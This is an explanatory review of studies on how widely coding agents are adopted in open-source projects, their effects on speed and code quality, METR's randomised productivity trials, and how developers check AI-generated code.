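In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) estimated that 22.2% to 28.7% of 128,018 projects had adopted agents by 21 February 2026. They searched for files, commits, branches and labels associated with 63 agents. The 22.2% consists of 15,467 projects with agent files and another 12,951 with no such files but with commits by agents. The first group includes some projects that only listed agent files in .gitignore, which tells the version control system what to leave out of the repository.

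The higher figure adds an estimate of the projects that the search missed. Among projects with agent files, only 61% also had detectable agent commits. Robbes and colleagues assumed that commits reveal the same share of adopters among projects without files. The 12,951 they found there would then be 61% of the true number:

12,951 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 21,220

Adding the 15,467 projects with files gives about 36,700, or 28.7%.

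Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping, and it works only if being caught once doesn't affect the chance of being caught again. Developers who hide their agent's files may well hide its signature too, which would make 28.7% too low. If some projects still have agent files but no longer use the agent, however, more than 61% of real users can be identified from commits, and 28.7% is too high. Robbes and colleagues call the estimate "a very rough approximation" but think it is more likely to be too low, partly because of a check on 500 projects where agent commits had dropped to zero. Half of them later added or changed agent files, which suggests they were still using agents but had stopped signing commits.

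Robbes and colleagues also checked a sample of the files, commits and pull requests they had matched, about 400 of each, and found very few clear errors. But they sampled only from projects with both agent files and agent commits. Errors are probably more common in projects with a single kind of trace, where one false match is enough to misclassify a non-adopter as an adopter.

For new projects, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, applied the same method in April 2026 to 12,794 projects created after late August 2025 and estimated adoption at 71.8% to 76.2%. About 6% of the projects behind the higher figure are extrapolated, compared with over a fifth for the 28.7%. Adoption in established projects also grew quickly over the winter. The estimate for the older projects was 15% to 19% in October 2025, and 26.5% to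 32.9% when the search was repeated.

Neither sample represents GitHub as a whole, which hosts hundreds of millions of projects, because both included only projects with at least ten stars (users' bookmarks), 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits. By contrast, Khosravani and Mockus found at least one agent commit between December 2025 and April 2026 in about 315,000 projects, under 0.2% of the repositories they searched. That percentage isn't a useful measure of adoption either, because so many repositories are copies or inactive.

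The size requirements matter most for new projects, which had at most seven months to meet them. Robbes and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may favour projects that use agents. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 300 of 1,000 new projects use agents, and that half of those reach the required size, compared with a tenth of the others. The sample would then contain 150 projects with agents and 70 without, so adoption would appear to be 68% instead of 30%. Many of the new projects in the study are tools for AI agents, and one person created more repositories with agent traces than Microsoft did.

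The 76% is still good evidence that agents are normal in new, active open-source projects that attract some attention, but weak evidence about a company maintaining a ten-year-old payroll system. Among the established projects in the February data, 26% of the youngest tenth had agent files, compared with 8% of the oldest tenth.

### What share of the code AI writes

A project counts as an adopter whether an agent made one of its commits or nearly all of them. Robbes and colleagues therefore also measured the share of commits since adoption that showed signs of AI assistance, and they call a project "pervasive" if that share is above 20%. Their February figures imply that about 3,550 of the 128,018 projects, or under 3%, were pervasive, while 22% had some trace of an agent. Among the newer projects, roughly a quarter were pervasive. Both estimates of pervasive use leave out some projects with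 very few commits since adoption, and any hidden AI use would raise them.

AI's share of the code depends on whether you count commits or lines. In the February data, the median AI-assisted commit added 31 lines and the median human commit 11. Suppose a developer makes ten commits in a week, seven by hand with 100 lines each and three with an agent with 300 lines each. The agent wrote 30% of the commits but 56% of the lines. If the developer deletes half of the agent's lines the following month, the agent wrote 39% of what remains. If the agent signed only one of its three commits, a researcher going by signatures would put its share of commits at 10%.

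A figure such as "40% of our code is written by AI" could therefore refer to very different amounts of work. To interpret it, a reader needs to know at least these things:

- whether it counts suggestions, commits or lines
- whether it counts code when the developer accepts it, when the team merges it or after later edits
- how it treats code that a person and an AI wrote together
- which people and projects the total includes

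A tool's acceptance rate can be very different from the share of code it writes. Robbes and colleagues cite a Meta study of its completion tool, CodeCompose, in which developers accepted 22% of suggestions and the tool wrote 8% of the company's code. *Evolving with AI* cites a study of another tool in which developers later deleted 18% of the AI code they had accepted and heavily rewrote another 7%.

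Hidden AI use probably affects new projects most. The median commit that appeared to be human-written added 29 lines in new projects, compared with 10 in older ones. Robbes and colleagues think it implausible that people suddenly began writing so much more, and suspect that agents made many of these commits without leaving a signature. The difference may also arise because developers add code in larger pieces when starting from scratch.

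### What developers use agents for

Robbes and colleagues sorted a random sample of 790 Claude Code commits by purpose. New features made up 36%, bug fixes 30%, documentation 11%, restructuring 10%, and routine upkeep, such as updating the outside code a project relies on, 7%. They cite an earlier study of human commits in which upkeep was the largest category at 31% and features made up 17%. Agents may do little upkeep partly because simpler bots already do much of it.

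Khosravani and Mockus searched commit messages for words associated with bug fixes and found them in 55% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 42% of human commits in the same projects. Their 55% is higher than the 30% in the other study partly because they count a commit as a fix if it adds a feature and mentions fixing an error along the way. In the other study, that commit counts as a feature.

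Studying only an agent's pull requests or only its commits can also give the wrong impression of what developers ask it to do. Devin, for example, both opens pull requests and commits directly. Among the contributions whose titles or messages stated a type, features made up 45% of its pull requests but 21% of its commits, while fixes made up 27% of its pull requests and 46% of its commits.

### Speed and complexity after adopting Cursor

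These counts don't measure whether agents make a project faster. Khosravani and Mockus report that in a handful of projects that adopted the agent OpenHands, commits rose from 270 before adoption to 1,841 afterwards. They warn against attributing the rise to the agent, because several of the projects had barely begun and would have grown anyway.

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, dealt with this problem by comparing projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with similar projects that had not. They took the first appearance of a Cursor configuration file as the date of adoption, and found 806 projects that had adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. They compared these with 1,380 projects that used the same main programming language and had similar age, activity and growth over the preceding months.

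Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. If adopters go from 1,000 to 1,500 new lines a month while similar projects go from 1,000 to 1,200, the estimated effect is 300 lines and not 500. Because the projects adopted Cursor at different times, He and colleagues used a more elaborate version with two steps. They first used data from projects without Cursor, including adopters before they adopted it, to predict what each adopter would have done otherwise:

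predicted result = the project's usual level + the effect of that month + the effect of its size, age and activity

They then subtracted this prediction from the actual result and averaged the differences over all months after adoption.

In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months. Averaged over the whole period, lines added rose by 29%. Commits rose by only 3%, which is indistinguishable from no change.

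The effects on the code lasted longer. Warnings from an automated tool that looks for likely faults rose by 30%, and code complexity rose by 42%. The complexity score estimates how hard code is to understand, based on features such as nested conditions. Larger projects have higher totals, but the prediction accounts for the number of lines, so growth alone shouldn't explain the increase. The amount of duplicated code did not change significantly.

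He and colleagues also found that projects tended to add fewer lines of code after their warnings and complexity had increased, which could explain why the early gain in speed faded. In the formula for time saved, code that is harder to understand should raise V, the time spent checking, and R, the time spent on repairs. This is an inference, because the study measured the code and not the time people spent reading it.

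The main weakness is that projects weren't randomly assigned to use Cursor. A developer may set it up just before a burst of planned work, and the burst would then look like an effect of the tool. Adopters and comparison projects had similar trends before adoption, which makes the comparison more credible but can't rule this out. A configuration file also doesn't show how many people used Cursor or for how long. Some comparison projects probably used other AI tools, so the results measure what Cursor added to ordinary practice at the time. Most adopters were small, with a median of three contributors.

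A follow-up, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), used a similar method to study agents that open pull requests. Development initially became much faster, but only in projects where the agent was the first AI tool the researchers could detect. Projects that already used an AI code editor gained little speed, or gained it only briefly. In both groups, warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%. These results suggest that a team already using one assistant may gain less speed from adding an agent than published success stories imply, and still see similar increases in warnings and complexity.

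Khosravani and Mockus found more encouraging signs. Developers reversed 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. People also fixed bugs in a file after an AI commit to it less often than chance would predict, although many commits were missing from the data and the researchers consider this result their weakest evidence on quality. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the Cursor study, because code can work correctly and still be hard for the next person to understand.

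### How much autonomy developers give agents

Repository traces reveal very little about how developers supervise coding assistants. The same signed commit could come from a developer who approved every step and rewrote half the result, or from one who wrote a one-sentence prompt and left the assistant unsupervised. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) points out that studies of agents' commits and pull requests do not show how developers' conversations with an assistant lead to what appears in the repository.

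The size of a commit is a poor measure of how closely a developer supervised the agent. AI-assisted commits are larger, which is consistent with developers handing over whole tasks, but a careful developer may direct an agent through twenty small steps and save them as one commit. Khosravani and Mockus judged that only 7 of 146 correctly identified commits were human work with an agent's credit added. Even when the agent wrote the code, the developer may have watched it closely as it worked.

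Permission settings are more promising. Many agents let developers choose which actions the agent may take alone, which need approval and which are forbidden. A team might let an agent read files freely, require approval for edits and block internet access. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* proposes using the settings stored in repositories to compare projects that give agents more freedom with those that supervise them closely. But the settings show only what an agent may do, not how carefully developers check its work. A developer who has to approve every command can still click "yes" without reading it, and one who lets the agent run freely in an isolated test environment may check the finished code line by line.

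## Controlled experiments on working speed

Logs and repositories record what developers did with an assistant, but not how long the same work would have taken without one. He et al. had to estimate that from similar projects, and they could not rule out that developers set up Cursor just before a busy month. In a randomised experiment, the people who get the tool, or the tasks they may use it for, are assigned at random, so busy months and easy tasks should be about equally common with and without the tool.

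### What random assignment does

Suppose a developer has 20 bugs to fix and gives ten of them to an assistant. If those ten take 40 minutes each and the others take 90, the assistant may have saved 50 minutes per bug, or the developer may have given it the easy ones. Flipping a coin for each bug keeps the developer from choosing. Both groups then include easy and hard bugs, and any difference in average time too large to be luck comes from the tool.

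With only 20 bugs, chance can strongly affect the result. Researchers therefore report a confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. If the interval includes zero, chance could account for the whole difference.

Researchers can randomise either people or tasks. If they randomise people, half of a company's developers might get a licence while the other half wait. This resembles a real purchase, but developers differ so much in speed that detecting a modest effect requires a great many of them. If researchers randomise tasks, each developer works both with and without AI and serves as their own comparison. A small group is then enough, provided its members agree to do about half of the work without AI. METR found developers willing to do this in early 2025 but had much more trouble finding them later that year.

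### Trials from 2022 to 2024

In an early laboratory trial of GitHub Copilot by Peng and colleagues, developers from the freelance site Upwork wrote a small web server. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that those with Copilot finished 56% faster, with an interval from 21% to 89%, and that less experienced developers gained more. In an internal Google trial, included in a review by Vukovic and colleagues, 96 engineers worked on a complex task typical of a large company. Those with three AI features, including code completion, were about 21% faster.

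Researchers set the tasks in both trials. Cui and colleagues instead studied developers doing their ordinary jobs, in three field experiments with 4,867 people at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) gives their combined result as 26% more completed tasks. It also cites another paper led by Cui for increases in weekly pull requests of 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture. The combined figure is above both ranges, so it must partly reflect the third company's results or a different method of calculation.

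Cui and colleagues counted pull requests rather than hours to measure output. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, object that AI can raise such counts without anyone getting more done. For example, a developer who starts splitting every change into two pull requests doubles the count while doing the same work.

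Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times but were not randomly assigned to do so. After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The number of work items that firms finished and put into use did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 productivity-related measures across the literature, but a typical study uses only five. So two trials can both report "a productivity gain of about 20%" when one measured time spent on a set task and the other counted pull requests.

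### METR's early-2025 trial

Becker and colleagues at METR wanted to measure how long real work takes. They recruited 16 experienced open-source developers who had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The projects were about ten years old on average, with more than a million lines of code and high standards for contributions.

Each developer listed real bugs, features and other tasks, in pieces of up to about two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. They mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They submitted each result as a pull request, dealt with the reviewers' comments and reported the time they had spent before and after review.

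The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the developers' own forecasts suggested that the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and Becker and colleagues corrected for this.

Because developers defined each task before the coin flip, they could not improve the result by writing longer code or dividing the work differently. When AI was allowed, they wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, so counting lines would have shown a large gain.

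The extra lines may mean that developers did more than the task required when they had AI, which would account for some of the 19% slowdown. But developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the others, when they should have slowed down more if this explanation were right.

### Predicted, felt and measured speed

Becker and colleagues collected forecasts from the developers and from outside experts before the tasks began. After the study, they asked the developers how AI had affected their working time.

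| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The developers, forecast | −24% |
| The developers, looking back | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it. Afterwards they believed they had needed 80 minutes, but they had actually needed 119.

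The developers generally estimated task times reasonably well. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Even the measured result depends on times that developers reported themselves. A developer can know how long a task took without knowing how AI affected that time.

The misjudgement may also explain how an optional tool could slow people down. Developers who cared only about speed would stop using AI if they knew it made them slower, so the worst result would be no change in speed. Becker and colleagues suggest the developers used AI too much because they overestimated it. Some also said working with AI took less effort, so they may have accepted slower work because it was easier, but the evidence for this is unclear.

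This gap is a good reason to doubt the size of the gains that respondents to METR's 2026 survey reported, but it can't be used to correct their answers. Subtracting 40 percentage points from every estimate would assume that people with newer tools and different work are wrong in the same direction and by the same amount.

### Why these developers were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: the overoptimism already described, the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of those projects, the AI's unreliable output, and the AI's lack of unwritten knowledge about the code.

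Developers using AI slowed down more on the kinds of task they knew well. One who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically on events such as a commit) thought AI had saved three hours. Another said an agent could not outperform the person who maintains a specialised part of the code. A third gave the example of a line that has to stay in the program because of an odd backward-compatibility case. The developers also know the data the code will handle, and it is hard to explain all of it to a model.

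The researchers found evidence against six explanations, including that developers were struggling with an unfamiliar editor or using AI when it was banned. They found only three cases of banned use in 54 screen recordings. They had mixed or no evidence on the remaining ten explanations. One of these was that developers who rely heavily on AI may have been less likely to join the study, a problem that became much more serious in the follow-up.

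Random assignment removes most of the alternative explanations that complicate studies of logs, so the trial is strong evidence about its own setting, but it is much weaker evidence about other teams. Becker and colleagues state that the trial does not show that AI slows most developers down, and that their results are compatible with large gains on new projects or in unfamiliar code.

A later reanalysis, *modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, estimated what repeated trials might find if the effect of AI varied as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. The results could plausibly range from 55% less time to 193% more, with a 66% to 79% probability of a slowdown. The width of that range depends on an assumption from other fields, but it is still a good reason not to apply the 19% figure to another company.

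### The late-2025 follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on 143 repositories, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial, and the data cover more than 800 tasks. Developers again listed their own tasks, and chance again decided whether they could use AI for each one. By this time, agents such as Claude Code and Codex had become common among open-source developers. METR (2026) reports the results of both trials:

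| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero. TFD (2026) independently reanalyzed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a 6% speed-up for all 57 developers together. Bowley (2026) notes in *METR’s developer productivity research* that people have nevertheless posted claims that the new research shows an 18% productivity boost. The 18% figure covers ten developers and is a reduction in time, which would correspond to 22% more work per hour.

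The figures for early 2025 (+19%) and late 2025 (−18%) also aren't directly comparable, because the first includes six developers who did not take part again. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but bases this on conversations with participants. It calls its own data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement.

### Missing tasks and missing people

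METR considers the new estimates unreliable mainly because developers did not submit some of their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they left tasks out because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

An invented example shows how this affects the result. A developer has ten tasks. Six take two hours each, with or without AI. The other four take five hours each by hand but one hour each with AI.

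| Tasks the developer submits | Total hours by hand | Total hours with AI | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 32 | 16 | −50% |
| The six ordinary tasks and two of the others | 22 | 14 | −36% |
| Only the six ordinary tasks | 12 | 12 | 0% |

The coin flip works in all three cases. If the developer submits only the six ordinary tasks, the experiment correctly finds that AI makes no difference to them, even though it would halve the time for the whole list. Researchers who see only the submitted tasks can't tell which row of the table applies.

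A growing share of developers told METR that they would not want to do half of their work without AI, so its second trial lost some of the people who expected the most from AI. METR believes that higher expectations were the main cause. But it had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Everyone in the second trial got the lower rate, so METR can't use the data to separate the two causes.

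Some developers also failed to finish tasks that a coin flip had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the tasks that are going slowly, the measured average time without AI will be too short, and the estimated benefit of AI too small.

METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true speed-up for these developers. This conclusion assumes that developers can recognise which tasks AI would speed up, but in the first trial their expectations were wrong on average. TFD checked the assumption against the tasks in the follow-up. The estimated speed-up was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest, which suggests that the forecasts were somewhat informative. However, TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference, and it gave no margin of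 error.

TFD also made a rough adjustment for the missing data. It assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing half resembled the cases with the largest gains, which raised the estimate from 6% to 20%. The assumption of half is a guess, because METR reported that 30% to 50% of developers withheld some tasks, which doesn't show what share of tasks they withheld. The missing tasks could also have larger gains than any in the data, such as a 90% reduction from 20 hours to two.

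### What counts as time on a task

METR also had trouble timing work done with agents, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. A developer might spend ten minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and write documentation during the 40 minutes it takes to run. Recording 50 minutes for the task would make the agent look slow, but recording ten would ignore any delay to the documentation from switching back and forth. METR could not rely on the times reported by people who ran several agents at once, which could be too long or too short.

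Some developers also told METR that the quality of their code, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. If so, even perfectly accurate timing would compare how long it took to produce different work.

Some participants had also begun to choose different kinds of task because they had agents. In a note on this problem, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day on four documents and four hours on four pull requests. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The same work now takes six hours instead of eight, a speed-up of 33%. If the engineer still spends four hours on each kind of task, they finish four documents and eight pull requests. That would have taken 12 hours without AI, so the speed-up on the new work is 50%.

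Under simplifying assumptions, including that the engineer divides the day to get the most value from it, the gain in value lies between those two figures. METR illustrates this with a simple formula:

value = √(documents × pull requests)

The value of a day's work then rises by 41%, from 4 to about 5.7. The range widens when AI has a more uneven effect on how long tasks take. If a pull request takes five hours by hand and one with AI, the speed-up is 67% on the old work and 200% on the new, and the value gained is 124%.

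Tasks that people would attempt only with AI don't suit a trial that may forbid its use. Excluding them lowers the measured speed-up but may bring it closer to the speed-up on work people would do anyway. METR's participants probably withheld both kinds of task. Leaving out work they would have done anyway weakens the estimate, because that is the work it should cover.

### What refusing to work without AI shows

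The developers who turned METR down gave up paid work on tasks of their own choosing. Their refusal is better evidence of attachment to the tools than a survey answer, which requires no sacrifice. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. For such people, AI is clearly more than something they have tried a few times.

METR does not say how many people declined, so their refusals can't be used to estimate an adoption rate. The refusals also reflect individual habits rather than a team's established practice.

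Refusal to join an experiment that takes AI away is ambiguous evidence about productivity. People might refuse because AI makes them much faster, because it makes the work more pleasant, or because they have lost the habit of working without it. In METR's first trial, many developers kept using Cursor even though tasks had taken longer with AI on average. But those who gain the most from AI also have the strongest reason to stay out of such an experiment, so their absence can't show that they are wrong about the benefit.

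### Measuring speed without an AI-free group

METR has considered several ways to address the problem. More people might follow the rules if trials were shorter and paid more. Randomising people instead of tasks would stop them from choosing which tasks to withhold, but some would have to do all their work without AI, so even more people would probably decline to take part.

Another approach is to estimate M, the time the work would have taken by hand, after it is done. In a prototype from February 2026, METR (2026) had a language model judge how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work in 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven METR staff. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times the time people actually spent. The researcher regards these figures as a soft upper bound and thinks the real productivity gain is substantially lower. People tend to give Claude Code the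 tasks it is good at, a selection effect that random assignment would have removed.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead used Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa applied standard economic models and concluded that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' effective output. The estimate assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with it.

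In a more recent METR experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (published November 2026), every participant used AI. METR randomly assigned them Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

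Since nobody has to work without AI, this design removes the main reason for refusing to take part. METR also chooses the task, so participants can't withhold tasks. But the pilot used a single task with an easily measured goal, and it shows only how much faster people worked with one model than with another. As *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out, the earlier field experiments compared work with AI to work without it. Comparing the 1.8 with METR's earlier percentages therefore can't show how the benefit of AI has changed.

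Timing a task also doesn't measure how well people understand the resulting code. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) summarises work by Balepur and colleagues, who found that students with coding agents did better at completing the initial task but understood the code less well. If they had to repair or extend that code a month later, they might lose some of the time they had saved.

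## Observation of developers: how they check AI code before submitting it

A timed experiment measures the total time for each task, which combines the time a developer spends directing the assistant, waiting for it and checking its code. Researchers have to watch developers work to measure these separately. The studies below follow the developer who directs the assistant until a colleague sees the change.

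### Methods of observation

Most of these studies start with a screen recording, which someone divides into short segments and labels by activity. When the typing stops for 20 seconds, an observer can't always tell whether the developer is reading the assistant's code or planning the next function. Developers can label their own pauses if they do it straight away, but two developers may use the same label differently.

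Fraser, Deng and Thai (2025), in *How customization supports developer engagement*, describe an eye-tracking study of student developers at UC Berkeley with one to five years of Python experience. The students gave nearly 19% of their visual attention to the AI chat during mechanical work, such as installing packages, but under 1% when they had to interpret complex code. During the complex work, they ignored even accurate suggestions so that they could stay in control and understand the code. Fraser and colleagues do not state how many students took part. They measured attention to the chat, not to AI-written code in the editor, so the result is better evidence of when students consult an assistant than of how carefully they check its code.

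Interviews and thinking aloud reveal people's reasons. But a developer with a researcher on the call may read more carefully than usual.

### Checking Copilot's suggestions in 2022

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied code completion in the August 2022 version of GitHub Copilot. They gave 21 programmers at a large organisation a set task of up to 20 minutes. They used Copilot's log to divide each session into segments, starting a new segment whenever a suggestion appeared or the programmer accepted or rejected one. Straight after the task, the programmers watched recordings of their sessions and gave each segment one of 12 labels, such as "writing new code", "waiting for suggestion" or "thinking/verifying suggestion".

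Developers spent 22.4% of the average session checking suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code. Checking and editing suggestions together took 34.3%. Including waiting and writing prompts, work specific to Copilot took about half the session.

Much of the checking would not show up in Copilot's log alone, because programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion before they had properly checked it. They often did this because Copilot was offering a function one line at a time and the lines made sense only together. For the suggestions they accepted early, checking took an average of 3 seconds before acceptance and 15 seconds in total. A company that measures V, the time spent checking, by how quickly its developers accept suggestions will therefore underestimate it.

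Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted without checking first, compared with 18% of those they had checked. Accepting suggestions before checking them inflates acceptance rates, because programmers later change many of the suggestions they accept.

Eleven of the 21 developers had never used Copilot before, and might have been quicker with practice. People also reread code they have written themselves, and nobody in the study worked without Copilot, so it can't show how much of the checking time Copilot added.

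### METR's recordings from early 2025

Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings from METR's first trial in segments of about ten seconds. They then excluded recordings that had technical faults, showed developers using AI when it was banned, or didn't closely match the time the developer had reported. This left 84 hours covering 74 tasks, and developers could use AI in 44 of them. In those 44, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information than in the tasks where AI was banned. They spent time instead on prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output, and they were idle somewhat more often.

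| | Mozannar and colleagues | Becker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main tool | Copilot completion, August 2022 | Cursor, early 2025 |
| Work | Set tasks of up to 20 minutes | Real tasks in mature projects, averaging two hours |
| Checking and fixing AI output | 34.3% of time | About 9% |
| Waiting for AI output | 4.2% | About 4% |
| AI output accepted | 34% of suggestions | Under 44% of generations |

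The drop from 34% to 9% doesn't mean checking became easier. Becker and colleagues had a separate label for testing and debugging, so the 9% probably leaves out time spent running AI code to see whether it worked. Developers never prompted the AI in 16% of the recordings where they could use it. Real tasks in a large project also involve plenty of work that a short exercise doesn't.

Reviewing AI output can explain only part of why tasks took 19% longer with AI. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, reviewing takes about 11 minutes (9% of the longer time) and waiting takes about 5 (4%). Together these come to less than the extra 19 minutes, and the gap is larger if AI saved any time on writing code. Prompting and failed attempts probably account for some of the rest. One developer reported wasting at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing all the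 changes and doing the work by hand.

These developers had high standards. In a survey after the trial, 75% said they read every line of AI-generated code. All said they had to modify it, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of livestreamed programming in which people spent over 20% of the time waiting for AI. This figure is probably out of date, because agents can run for much longer than the early-2025 tools usually did.

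### How experienced developers work with agents

The livestreamed sessions were examples of "vibe coding", in which people trust the AI and largely ignore the code. Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether experienced professionals work like this. Between August and October 2025, they observed 13 developers, for 45 minutes each, thinking aloud while using agents on tasks they had chosen. The researchers also interviewed these 13 and surveyed another 99 developers. All the developers had at least three years of professional experience.

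Eleven of the 13 developers kept control of the design during planning, and the other two spent the session debugging. Of the 11, eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a draft by the agent, and one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it. An error is easy to fix at this stage because the developer can change a sentence instead of reworking finished code.

Developers limited how much they asked the agent to do at once. The median developer gave it 1.8 steps per prompt. Two had plans of more than 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. Another wrote three steps for a feature that lets users score annotations, then told the agent to do only the first. Small tasks produce changes short enough to read while the developer still remembers their purpose.

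Nine of the 13 developers were working within their own expertise, and they carefully reviewed every change. Three were working on unfamiliar tasks and let the agent lead. They didn't necessarily read its code, but they watched what the agent and the program did. Two of these three refused to let the agent install extra packages, and one used a debugger to fix code that misbehaved. The remaining developer wrote the code himself and used the agent mainly for explanations.

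Some developers ran tests from the command line, and others clicked through the program to see if it worked. Five tested more systematically when using agents, including one who had the agent write tests for every change. They still tested user interfaces, databases and remote applications by hand.

Of the nine developers who reviewed every change, five told the agent to fix problems, one of them to "keep everything in the chat context". The other four edited the code themselves, and one found that this saved explaining everything again later. When a change wasn't worth repairing, developers could use version control to return to an earlier version. In METR's trial, developers who rejected the AI's work either tried another prompt or gave up on it.

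The study's title is fair if "control" includes watching how a program behaves, since the developers didn't always read the code. The three who read least were working outside their own field. That is understandable, because unfamiliar code takes longer to read and its faults are harder to spot. But faults with no visible symptoms, such as security holes, are therefore most likely to be missed when developers are working with unfamiliar code.

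The sample was small, and the researchers recruited most participants through their own networks. The survey targeted people active in AI-related projects, so its respondents probably like these tools more than most developers do.

Developers can also supervise an agent's actions while it works. Of 203 respondents in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions and 53% restricted the agent's access, but only 20% logged or audited what it did. An approval step can stop an agent from deleting a customer database, but it doesn't show whether the code handles discounts correctly.

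### Running code instead of reading it

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, observed a quicker style of checking. They developed a model that describes each moment of programming by the developer's intention, action, supporting tool and emotion. For example, a developer might try to resolve an error by editing a prompt in an AI tool, and feel slightly negative. The 76 participants, most recruited in university classes, had 25 minutes for a Python or Java task and then labelled their own recordings. Sixty-two could use AI, and most of those chose ChatGPT.

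People using AI ran code more often and did less "reading and comprehension". In a session of 20 labelled intervals, that means about two more spent running code and three fewer spent reading. Wu and colleagues call this routine "prompt-run-check". On the Python task, participants often pasted in the AI's code, ran it and moved on if it seemed to work.

Of the 62 people with AI, 32 finished every part of their task, but only 10 got every part right. The other 22 had made at least one mistake that they had not noticed or had not fixed, which shows that code can run and look finished when it is wrong. Nobody in the group without AI finished, so these results don't favor working without it.

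The study can't establish that AI caused people to read less. Wu and colleagues put those who rarely or never used AI for programming in the group without it, so the groups differed from the start. Participants with AI also used search engines much less, so some of the reading they skipped was probably web pages rather than code. Few participants used agents.

Scientists seem to check AI-generated code in a similar way. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) sorted researchers' descriptions of how they check this code. Of these descriptions, 53% mentioned running the code to see that it produced no errors, 19% mentioned reading it and under 3% mentioned using a test suite. Relying on an error-free run is risky in scientific work, because an analysis with the wrong formula can still run and produce a believable graph.

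### How many developers always check

A headline finding of Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) is that "only 48% of developers always check their AI-assisted code before committing". Sonar sells SonarQube, an automated code-checking tool, which a chapter of the report calls "the essential verification layer for AI code". The company therefore gains if readers conclude that developers check too little.

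Sonar surveyed 1,149 developers in October 2025. It asked how far they agreed with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it":

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Completely agree | 48% |
| Somewhat agree | 27% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 11% |
| Somewhat disagree | 11% |
| Completely disagree | 3% |

The 48% counts only developers who completely agreed that they always check AI code. Those who "somewhat agree" probably check most of the time, so it would be just as accurate to report that 75% agree and 14% disagree. The question also doesn't define "check", so a developer who reads every line and one who runs the program once could both completely agree.

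In Sonar's survey, only 4% of developers completely agreed that they trust AI code to be functionally correct. Sonar says the other 96% "don't fully trust" it, though that group includes people who somewhat agreed.

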